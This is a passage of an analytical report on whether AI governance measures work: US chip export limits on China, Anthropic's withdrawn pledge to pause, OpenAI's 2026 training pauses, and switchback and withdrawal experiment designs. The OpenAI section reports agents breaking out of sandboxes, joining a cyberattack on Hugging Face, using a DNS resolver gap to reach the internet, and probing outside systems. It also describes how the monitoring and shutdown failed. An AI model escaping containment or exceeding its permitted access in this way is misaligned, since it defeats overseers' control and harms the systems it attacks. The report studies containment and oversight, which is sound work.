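A gap of three months sounds like evidence that chips hardly matter. It may not be, because AI improves so fast that even a large shortage of computing power costs only months. Suppose that the leading developers use four times as much computing power each year, and that better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. Their effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. If a follower has equally good methods but only 1/k of the leader's computing power, its lag in years is

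lag = ln(k) / ln(12)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 11 months behind. The formula also gives the shortage of computing power that would explain a measured lag.

| Measure of the gap | Lag | Leader's advantage in computing power, if nothing else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 1.5 times |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 1.9 times |
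| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 2.3 times |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 5 to 8 times |

The growth rates are assumptions, and if growth were slower, the same lag would mean a smaller advantage. But the table shows that the measured gaps are consistent with anything from a mild shortage to a severe one.

Factors other than chips also affect the gap. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, almost three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta faces no chip limits either, and its earlier model Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind. A Chinese lag of 64 or 93 days therefore can't be attributed to chips alone. The comparison doesn't rule out that more chips would have helped Moonshot, because Moonshot may simply be better than Amazon at building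 models.

Chinese developers may also have closed some of the gap through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This would save computing power, and chip limits cannot prevent it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, reports Moonshot's reply that its earlier K3 model improved mainly because of original changes to the model's design. The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but defences can miss some distillation, and a developer can keep using answers it collected earlier.

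Raschka's figures also leave out unreleased models. If American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider.

### How many chips got through?

Legal sales have been small by Nvidia's standards. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so licensed sales to China made up about 2% of it.

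The main obstacle to those sales was the Chinese government, which restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology even though Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Attributing all of China's chip shortfall in 2026 to the US limits would therefore overstate their effect.

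Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The newest estimate is much larger, though it isn't limited to one year. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips.

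According to the think tank IFP, two million H200s provide about as much computing power as one OpenAI-sized company has. If the smuggled chips are similarly powerful, a million of them would give all of China's developers combined about half of what OpenAI had. That is a large leak for a ban, but China's developers would still be severely short of computing power compared with the whole American industry.

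Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. His admission carries more weight than his denial because Nvidia had a commercial reason to say that the existing rules were working.

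Figures for China's total computing power are incomplete. One inventory of large AI computing clusters put the US share at about 75% and China's at about 15% in early 2025, but it covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. It also counted chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia used entirely by a Chinese company did not count as Chinese.

Chinese developers have described a shortage of computing power. In December 2025, DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had narrower general knowledge because it was trained with less computing power. The following month, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Developers have a motive to blame hardware when their models fall short, but both statements are consistent with the small number of chips imported legally.

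They also point to an effect of the limits that the gap between the best models does not measure. Companies need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them. Even if China's best model were only three months behind, the limits could leave Chinese companies serving far fewer people, or running far fewer AI agents, than American ones.

### Did the limits build up China's chip industry?

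The argument that the limits backfired doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they may have given Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a market without Nvidia, which subsidies could never provide. Customers bring revenue and help a chipmaker find faults and improve its software. If this goes on long enough, China will no longer need American chips, and the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to impose limits.

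Output has been rising from a low base. Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Even if it did, those chips would have less total processing power than the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

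Some of the chips that Huawei sold contained processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC produced more than two million of these processors for an intermediary before it stopped in 2024. Huawei's chip sales therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make, and some of them are evidence of evasion.

To show that the limits backfired, a critic has to compare Chinese chip output with what it would have been without them. China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The United States also restricts the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers need, which lowers production, while the sales limits raise it. Total output shows only the combined effect.

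Washington offered to sell China the H200, and Beijing refused. Supporters of the limits can argue from this that selling China more chips doesn't keep it dependent on American suppliers. Critics can answer that Beijing refused because it had learned from three years of limits not to rely on those suppliers. In that case the refusal is a lasting effect of the limits, and lifting them in 2026 could not show what would have happened if the United States had never imposed them.

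### The case that they worked in part

Chinese buyers have gone to great trouble and expense to get around the limits by renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones, which they would not do if the limits had no effect on supply. When Washington opened the way to H200 sales, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock, according to IFP. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, rose to $2.8 million in November 2026.

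A rising price is decent evidence that supply is short, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, so it would be more useful to compare the price in China with the price elsewhere. If smuggled racks cost much more than legal ones, the limits are raising costs. A premium that shrinks over time would suggest that smugglers are getting better at smuggling.

This evidence supports the first two links. Chinese companies have had fewer chips than they wanted, and paid more for some of them. Evidence for the last link is much weaker, because no one knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without the limits. If they would have been four months behind anyway, the limits have achieved almost nothing so far. If they would have caught up, the limits have given the United States about three months. That is enough time for an extra round of safety tests on a new model, but much less than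 supporters of a long lead had in mind.

### Buying early and waiting it out

Before-and-after figures for chip sales are unreliable because buyers act on what they expect. Suppose a company normally buys 1,000 chips a month and learns that a rule starting in six months will halve its purchases. It buys 3,000 extra chips before then.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Total for the year |
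|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Rule comes as a surprise | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Company stockpiles first | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

If the company stockpiles chips before the rule takes effect, sales then fall by two-thirds, which makes the rule look stronger than if it had come as a surprise. Yet at the end of the year the company has as many chips as it would have had with no rule. Sales figures therefore overstate the rule's effect, while measures of the company's computing power don't show it until the stockpiled chips become outdated.

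Chinese companies have had plenty of warning of US chip restrictions. After the October 2023 rule, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cited press reports that updates would come at least once a year, which gave companies a reason to buy early. In the summer of 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, months before the December rule restricted it. The same happened before the 2026 rule on rented chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* revealed the plan before the government published it. On 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described companies hurrying to reserve computing power. A study that compares rentals in early November with rentals in the spring of 2027 will probably overstate the fall, because it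 starts from a rush.

A company that expects a ban to be repealed and has some chips in reserve will postpone both buying more chips and switching to Huawei's. Switching means rewriting software and retraining engineers, which isn't worth doing for a ban that may last three months. Sales of the banned chip then drop sharply during the ban while Chinese chipmakers gain little, and orders surge after the repeal. Someone who looked only at April to July 2025 might have concluded that a ban on the H20 would not help Huawei, when H20 buyers may just have been waiting for the repeal.

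Waiting is reasonable because the government reversed the H20 ban within months, suspended the blacklist extension within weeks and never enforced the diffusion rule. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the November 2026 rule came as Trump was preparing for talks with China's president, Xi Jinping. Chinese companies may therefore see the rule as something he could trade away. Doubt about whether a policy will last can also inflate orders when the limits are loose. Chinese companies may have ordered some of their two million H200s as insurance against the next ban, in which case the orders would overstate how many they needed.

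### What would separate a wrong theory from a partial test

A small gap could mean either that computing power matters less than the theory implies or that Chinese companies got too much of it for the limits to be a real test. The November 2026 rule could show which explanation is right if the government keeps it in force and somebody measures both the chips and the models.

| | Chinese access to restricted chips falls sharply | Access hardly changes |
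|---|---|---|
| The gap widens | Supports the theory | Something else widened the gap |
| The gap stays at three or four months | Counts against the theory | Implementation failure, and no test of the theory |

Under the lag formula, the gap should grow by roughly ln(2) / ln(12) years, or about three and a half months, if the rule halves the computing power that Chinese developers would otherwise have had. Since a single release can move the gap by that much, the test would need to average the gap over a year or more of releases, preferably on private questions.

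Comparing Chinese companies with each other could provide an earlier answer. Some received H200s in 2026 and others didn't, and some relied on rented chips they may lose access to in February 2027. If developers that lose access fall behind others that had similar models beforehand, computing power matters. The comparison would be most reliable for developers that lose access because a foreign data centre's owner fails to get a licence, since that has little to do with how good their models are.

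The most useful way to test the claim that the limits backfired is to compare China's output of chips that the United States restricts with its output of unrestricted chips. Much faster growth in AI chips than in chips for cars or household appliances would fit the claim. But demand for AI chips is growing faster everywhere, so the comparison also has to subtract the same difference in growth outside China.

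## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Governments imposed the chip limits, the order against Fable and Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but AI companies also set limits on themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models without suitable safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before the hardest requirements had applied. Later that year OpenAI twice paused some of its training, and resumed it each time after making changes.

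### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Under the policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

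Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its promise was clearest at the levels where it was easiest to keep. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need. When it announced version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the later safeguards to be too difficult for one company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

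### How Anthropic loosened it

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed one of the ASL-3 security requirements. These requirements are meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. They had covered theft by Anthropic's employees, but the new version excluded employees who already had some access to systems that process the weights.

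Anthropic called the change minor. For Opus 4, ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of an amateur making a weapon, and Anthropic argued that such a person was unlikely to steal a model to do it. Whether the change was minor depends on how many employees had that access, which Anthropic did not say.

Anthropic may have learned more about the risk as the release approached and honestly concluded that the old requirement was too strict. Or it may have been unable to meet the requirement in time, in which case the original rule would have forced it to delay the release or find a stopgap. The public record fits both explanations. Checking only whether Anthropic followed its policy on release day would show that it did, because the policy had changed the week before. A stricter check would compare the company's security with the version of the policy in force before it knew which model the rule would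 affect.

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to stop. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. After further revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

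Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Landymore quotes these remarks in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, along with Kaplan's denial that the change was a U-turn.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Fixed thresholds only partly solve this, because the company can also loosen their requirements little by little, as it did in May 2025.

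*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it warns that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

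### What a promise can do before anyone has to keep it

A promise to stop can change behaviour long before it applies (an announcement effect). Suppose a new model will earn $50 million a week and its safeguards take 20 weeks to build. If the company starts building them only when the model crosses the threshold, it has to wait 20 weeks and loses $1 billion. Starting 20 weeks earlier avoids the loss. But if managers think there is an even chance that the company will rewrite the rule instead of waiting, the expected loss from starting late falls to $500 million, and they have less reason to start early.

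Anthropic says the policy did have this effect. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost.

Anthropic might have built the classifiers without the promise. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial and legal reasons to keep it from helping terrorists, and some rivals introduced similar classifiers. The months after Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 provide a rough test, because work on safeguards should have slowed if the promise had been the main reason for it. Instead, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. This suggests that other motives were strong by then, although teams and habits that the promise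 helped to create may have remained. Internal schedules and budgets from 2023 to 2025 would be better evidence, particularly if they showed managers scheduling safeguard work earlier to avoid a delay.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. But both companies might have published policies without Anthropic's example, because governments were also asking for them. The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul.

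The form of the rivals' policies is better evidence of influence than their timing. A company that wanted only to satisfy a summit could have published general principles, but the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds with required safeguards. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The resemblance to Anthropic's policy makes it more likely that Anthropic had some influence, though researchers at several companies were discussing such rules at the time.

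Some of these effects would count as carryover because they have outlasted the promise. California, New York and the EU now expect developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform these rules. However, a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop training.

### A failed idea or changed incentives?

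Anthropic gives three reasons for restructuring the policy, and they bear on different parts of the original idea.

| Anthropic's reason | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Using fixed thresholds to persuade others of a danger |
| No single company may be able to build the highest levels of safeguards | Making the promise alone |
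| Governments have put growth and competitiveness ahead of safety | The hope that others would join in |

The first reason comes closest to showing that the idea was wrong. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

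When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. By the company's own account, the thresholds still worked as an internal trigger. They worked less well for convincing governments and rivals, because uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weak argument for making everyone else slow down.

The second reason is also substantial. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept a rule that required such security, it might have had to stop training for years. It could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it says this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

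Competition is harder to accept as a new discovery, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and was giving his own view, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The clause makes the withdrawal less of a breach, but it also means the promise was weaker from the start than many people thought. Anyone who read it had reason to doubt that Anthropic would stop while others continued.

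Critics suspect commercial motives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, called version 3 "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". This criticism is only partly convincing, because Anthropic did build and pay for the ASL-3 safeguards. Khlaaf also argues that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do. That criticism would stand even if Anthropic had kept every promise in the policy, because it is about what the policy was for.

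Anthropic probably did not rewrite its safety policy to please the Pentagon, because it refused what the Pentagon was asking for. Landymore points to the timing, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive to loosen the limits on military use of Claude or face penalties on the same day the company announced version 3. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not give way on either, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk.

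The withdrawal alone doesn't show whether the idea was mistaken or Anthropic's incentives changed, because either could have led to it. Low commitment could explain both the early loosening and the later retreat, as with the Federal Reserve's weakest attempts to lower inflation. It would help to know whether Anthropic expected its next models to need safeguards it did not have. If it did, keeping the promise was about to become very expensive, and incentives are the more likely explanation. Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy, so its record provides no evidence about whether pausing makes AI development safer.

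### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed a serious containment failure. AI companies test unreleased models in sandboxes, computer environments that should be cut off from the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, and that hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July.

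OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It described both steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two weeks had ended. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold.

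A second concern was Astra, a model then in development that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability, and told Axios that it was slowing the model's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Much of the work on Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold.

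OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of such a model, so OpenAI did have to act on a conditional promise. If Anthropic's policy inspired the framework, the policy deserves some of the credit, even though Anthropic had dropped its own promise six months earlier. How much is hard to measure, because the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to slow down.

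The second pause began after an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox on 20 September. The agent was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web, but it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and it used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to stop all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

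| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face, and later Astra's hacking ability | An agent reached a public chatbot |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and many research runs that used code or tools | All training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |
| Changes before work resumed | Stronger sandboxes, more network barriers and wider monitoring | Tighter security and no internet access for frontier training |
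| Conditions for restarting, announced in advance | None for the two-week pause | Confirm that the gap is closed, and carry out more security tests |
| What did not restart at once | The largest planned run and much of the work on Astra | Training of the model that had escaped, which OpenAI abandoned |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. But only the affected run stopped on 20 September, and OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so the full stop may have lasted as little as six days. The public did not learn that work had resumed until 23 October, from Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

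### September as a test of the August measures

The September escape is useful evidence about the first pause because a month earlier OpenAI had published a description of how its new safeguards should work, so readers can compare the plan with what happened at each step.

| Step | OpenAI's plan in August | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model offline | Several barriers, so that one breach does not give internet access | The agent got through a gap in the DNS filter |
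| Raise the alarm | An alert within 30 minutes | An alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question |
| Stop the run | Staff pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert |

The times in the last column come from *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so the delay came afterwards. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not.

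Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. This is true of the measures for keeping models offline and stopping them quickly, but detection worked better than planned. Saying that the first pause "failed" would obscure this difference and what the company needed to repair.

The September incident was also, as far as anyone knows, much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. The August measures may have helped, but the incidents are too different to show this, since one involved a single agent looking for information and the other involved thousands of agents in a hacking test. OpenAI's account may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

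### Completed or reversed?

A company that says it will stop until it has repaired a fault, and restarts once it has done so, has completed its pause rather than reversed it. Critics can still say that it set the conditions for restarting too low. The length of a pause doesn't matter much by itself, since six days may be plenty for closing a gap in a filter but far too short for working out why a model tries to escape.

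OpenAI said it would keep the second pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses), according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first condition is fairly precise, since testers can try the same route again and see whether it works. The second doesn't specify how much testing is needed or what result the system must achieve, so almost any extra testing would satisfy it.

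*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told the Associated Press it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence, so only OpenAI can say when it has been met.

On the available evidence, the second pause was completed. The first is harder to classify because OpenAI published no conditions before the two weeks ended, so outsiders can't tell whether it restarted because the work was done or because it was unwilling to wait longer. The September escape shows that OpenAI's containment was still inadequate, but the company may have met its own conditions and found out later that they were the wrong ones.

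A third possibility is that a company meets its conditions by rewriting them, as Anthropic's change of May 2025 illustrates. To rule this out for a pause, someone has to record the conditions when the pause starts and compare them with the facts when it ends.

OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Under its 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. These people can see the evidence, but they also answer for a company that loses money and time while training is stopped.

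Outsiders can sometimes show that containment has failed, as Transluce tries to do by looking for traces of agents on the internet. Finding no traces doesn't show that containment is working, because the search may have missed them. To confirm that OpenAI had met its conditions, an independent tester would need to try the DNS route on the repaired system and see the results of the red-teaming. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations.

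A safety case would make such a review easier. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the pause ended, said that safety documentation should be required before any such training run continues. But it described full safety cases as something the company was still working towards, so the restart was probably not based on one.

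### What would show that the pause reduced risk

A model can't escape while it is switched off, so a pause reduces risk for as long as it lasts, but a short pause reduces it only a little. If escapes happen once a month on average, stopping everything for eleven days prevents about 0.4 escapes. Any lasting benefit has to come from the repairs, and OpenAI could have made some of those while training continued. The repairs count as a benefit of the pause only if it made them faster or more thorough, for example by freeing engineers from other work or by giving managers a strong reason to finish.

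A quiet period after the restart would be some evidence that the repairs worked. Suppose again that escapes had been happening once a month, and that a successful repair ends them. If the repair had achieved nothing, the probability of two months without an escape would be e^(−2), or about 14%, so two such months would give a likelihood ratio of 7.4 in favour of the repair. If OpenAI finds and reports only half of all escapes, the ratio falls to 2.7. Incidents can also come to light late, as when OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other, previously undisclosed incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.

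Direct tests of the safeguards would give a faster and clearer answer. OpenAI could run the same model in a copy of the old sandbox and in the new one, with both cut off from the real internet, and publish how often the model escapes from each. It could also stage an escape without warning staff and measure how long the run continues after the first forbidden connection.

The second test matters because of how OpenAI has described its new controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, though, two and a half hours passed between the alert and the stop, and a faster system shortens only the delay after someone gives the order. The more relevant change is that a run should now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI had expected an automatic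 stop in September too, so a successful drill would be much better evidence than a description of the design.

### Can one company afford to stop?

OpenAI paused twice while its rivals continued, which seems to contradict Kaplan's argument that a pause by one company makes no sense. In August Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That response is not entirely reassuring, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported a day earlier that Anthropic had found evidence that its models, too, had broken into real systems during tests.

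But OpenAI's pauses were short and partial, and it knew roughly what it had to repair. They show that a leading company can withstand losing some weeks of training. The promise that Anthropic dropped could have required it to stop until it had security that RAND considers impossible today. OpenAI now argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and has proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's pauses are decent evidence that short pauses for specific repairs are practical, but little evidence of whether any company would keep a promise to stop for years.

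## How to measure a measure that was switched on and off

Italy's ban and the order against Fable ended early, which makes them harder to judge. But the ending of a measure can also help show whether it had any effect, because it gives researchers a second change to observe. Psychologists and doctors sometimes withdraw a treatment on purpose for this reason.

### Taking a treatment away

Suppose a clinic starts sending smokers encouraging text messages, and they smoke less. The messages may have helped, or cigarette prices may have risen that week. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* uses a similar example to explain the withdrawal design. The researcher records how much people smoke before treatment, starts the treatment, stops it, and usually starts it again. If people smoke more once the messages stop, even though cigarettes are still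 expensive, the price rise cannot explain the pattern. ChatGPT's return to Italy similarly helped rule out other explanations for the fall in coding.

*Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* used this design over eight weeks to test whether self-monitoring and video examples helped teenagers hold conversations. The teenagers had four sessions without the support, six with it, five without it and four with it again. The support was therefore switched on or off three times, and professional guidelines call for showing an effect at least three times, according to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (2016).

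To show the value of each extra switch, the table lists how often results would move in the predicted direction at every switch if the treatment did nothing and results varied at random from one period to the next. The last column assumes that an effective treatment always produces the predicted pattern.

| Periods | Probability of the pattern by luck | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Off, on | 1/2 | 2 |
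| Off, on, off | 1/3 | 3 |
| Off, on, off, on | 5/24 | 4.8 |

Luck makes all three changes go in the expected direction more often than the 1 in 8 that coin tosses would give, because a worse period tends to follow an unusually good one anyway. Direction alone is therefore fairly weak evidence, and researchers also need to compare the size of the changes with the normal variation. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* cites guidelines that require at least three measurements in each period and recommend five.

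The calculation also requires that the dates of the switches be unrelated to the outcome. A researcher can ensure this, but the condition isn't met when a government lifts a restriction because incidents have fallen.

### Effects that outlast the measure

A withdrawal design works only if the effect ends when the measure does. If the teenagers had learned to hold conversations without support, they would have kept doing so after it ended, and a successful treatment would have looked useless.

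An experiment on the social network X found what looks like this kind of carryover. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023: an algorithmic feed, in which X's algorithm chose and ordered the posts, or a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, but those who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

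Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Researchers who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no effect on political opinions. Alternatively, the two groups may respond differently to algorithms. The algorithm was X's default, so the 24% who were not using it at the start had probably chosen to avoid it. The data on which accounts people followed make carryover more likely, but they don't rule out a difference between the groups.

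The same problem could affect an AI rule. If a company adds age checks because of an order and keeps them when the order lapses, nothing changes on that date, and a critic may conclude that the order did nothing. An outcome that returns to its earlier level when a measure ends is evidence that the measure worked, but an unchanged outcome may mean that the measure had no effect or that its effect lasted. To tell which, an evaluator has to look at what happened when the measure began and check whether the company removed the age checks after it ended.

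### Switching at random

Technology companies often test a change by switching it on and off many times. A ride-hailing company that wants to test a new pricing formula can't simply give it to half the drivers in a city, because their behaviour would affect the other half. Instead, it can switch the whole city between the old and new formulas. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out how to do this when the setting in one period also affects later periods.

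An invented example shows why carryover matters. Suppose 100 people a day misuse an AI model when its safety filter has been off for a while, and 60 do when it has been on for a while. The filter's true effect is then 40 fewer cases a day. Each day with the filter on prevents 20 cases that day and 20 the next day, because some of the people it blocks don't come back at once.

| Schedule | Average with filter on | Average with filter off | Estimated effect |
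|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every day | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every day | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Four days on, four days off | 65 | 95 | 30 |
| Four days on, four days off, ignoring the first day after each switch | 60 | 100 | 40 |

Bojinov and colleagues count only the periods in which the setting has stayed the same long enough for the effects of earlier settings to pass. If the company tosses the coin too often, few periods qualify, and if it tosses too rarely, it has too few independent comparisons. They find it best to toss a fair coin about as often as the effects of a setting take to pass, with the first and last stretches twice as long as the rest. For example, if a price change affects a city for two hours, the company should toss the coin about every two hours.

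The method relies on three assumptions:

- People don't change what they do now because of settings still to come. Random switching helps, since nobody knows the next setting.
- The effects of each setting end within a limited time. Bojinov and colleagues also describe a way to estimate that time by running several experiments.
- The chosen setting really applies to everyone, so nobody evades it.

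In many systems the effects of a switch fade gradually and never quite reach zero. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies this case and recommends discarding the data from just after each switch. In its model, halving the error of a standard switchback takes at least eight times as much data, but only a little over four times as much if that data is discarded. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) adds that companies often run several experiments at once, and that one can distort the results of another.

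Switchbacks suit filters and monitoring tools, which a company can turn on and off without telling users. They are a poor fit for most government restrictions, because users who knew that a ban might end tomorrow would often just wait. And if a limit on chip sales takes about three years to have its full effect on AI models, a switchback with ten periods, each set by a coin toss, would take thirty years.

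### Comparing places where a measure ended

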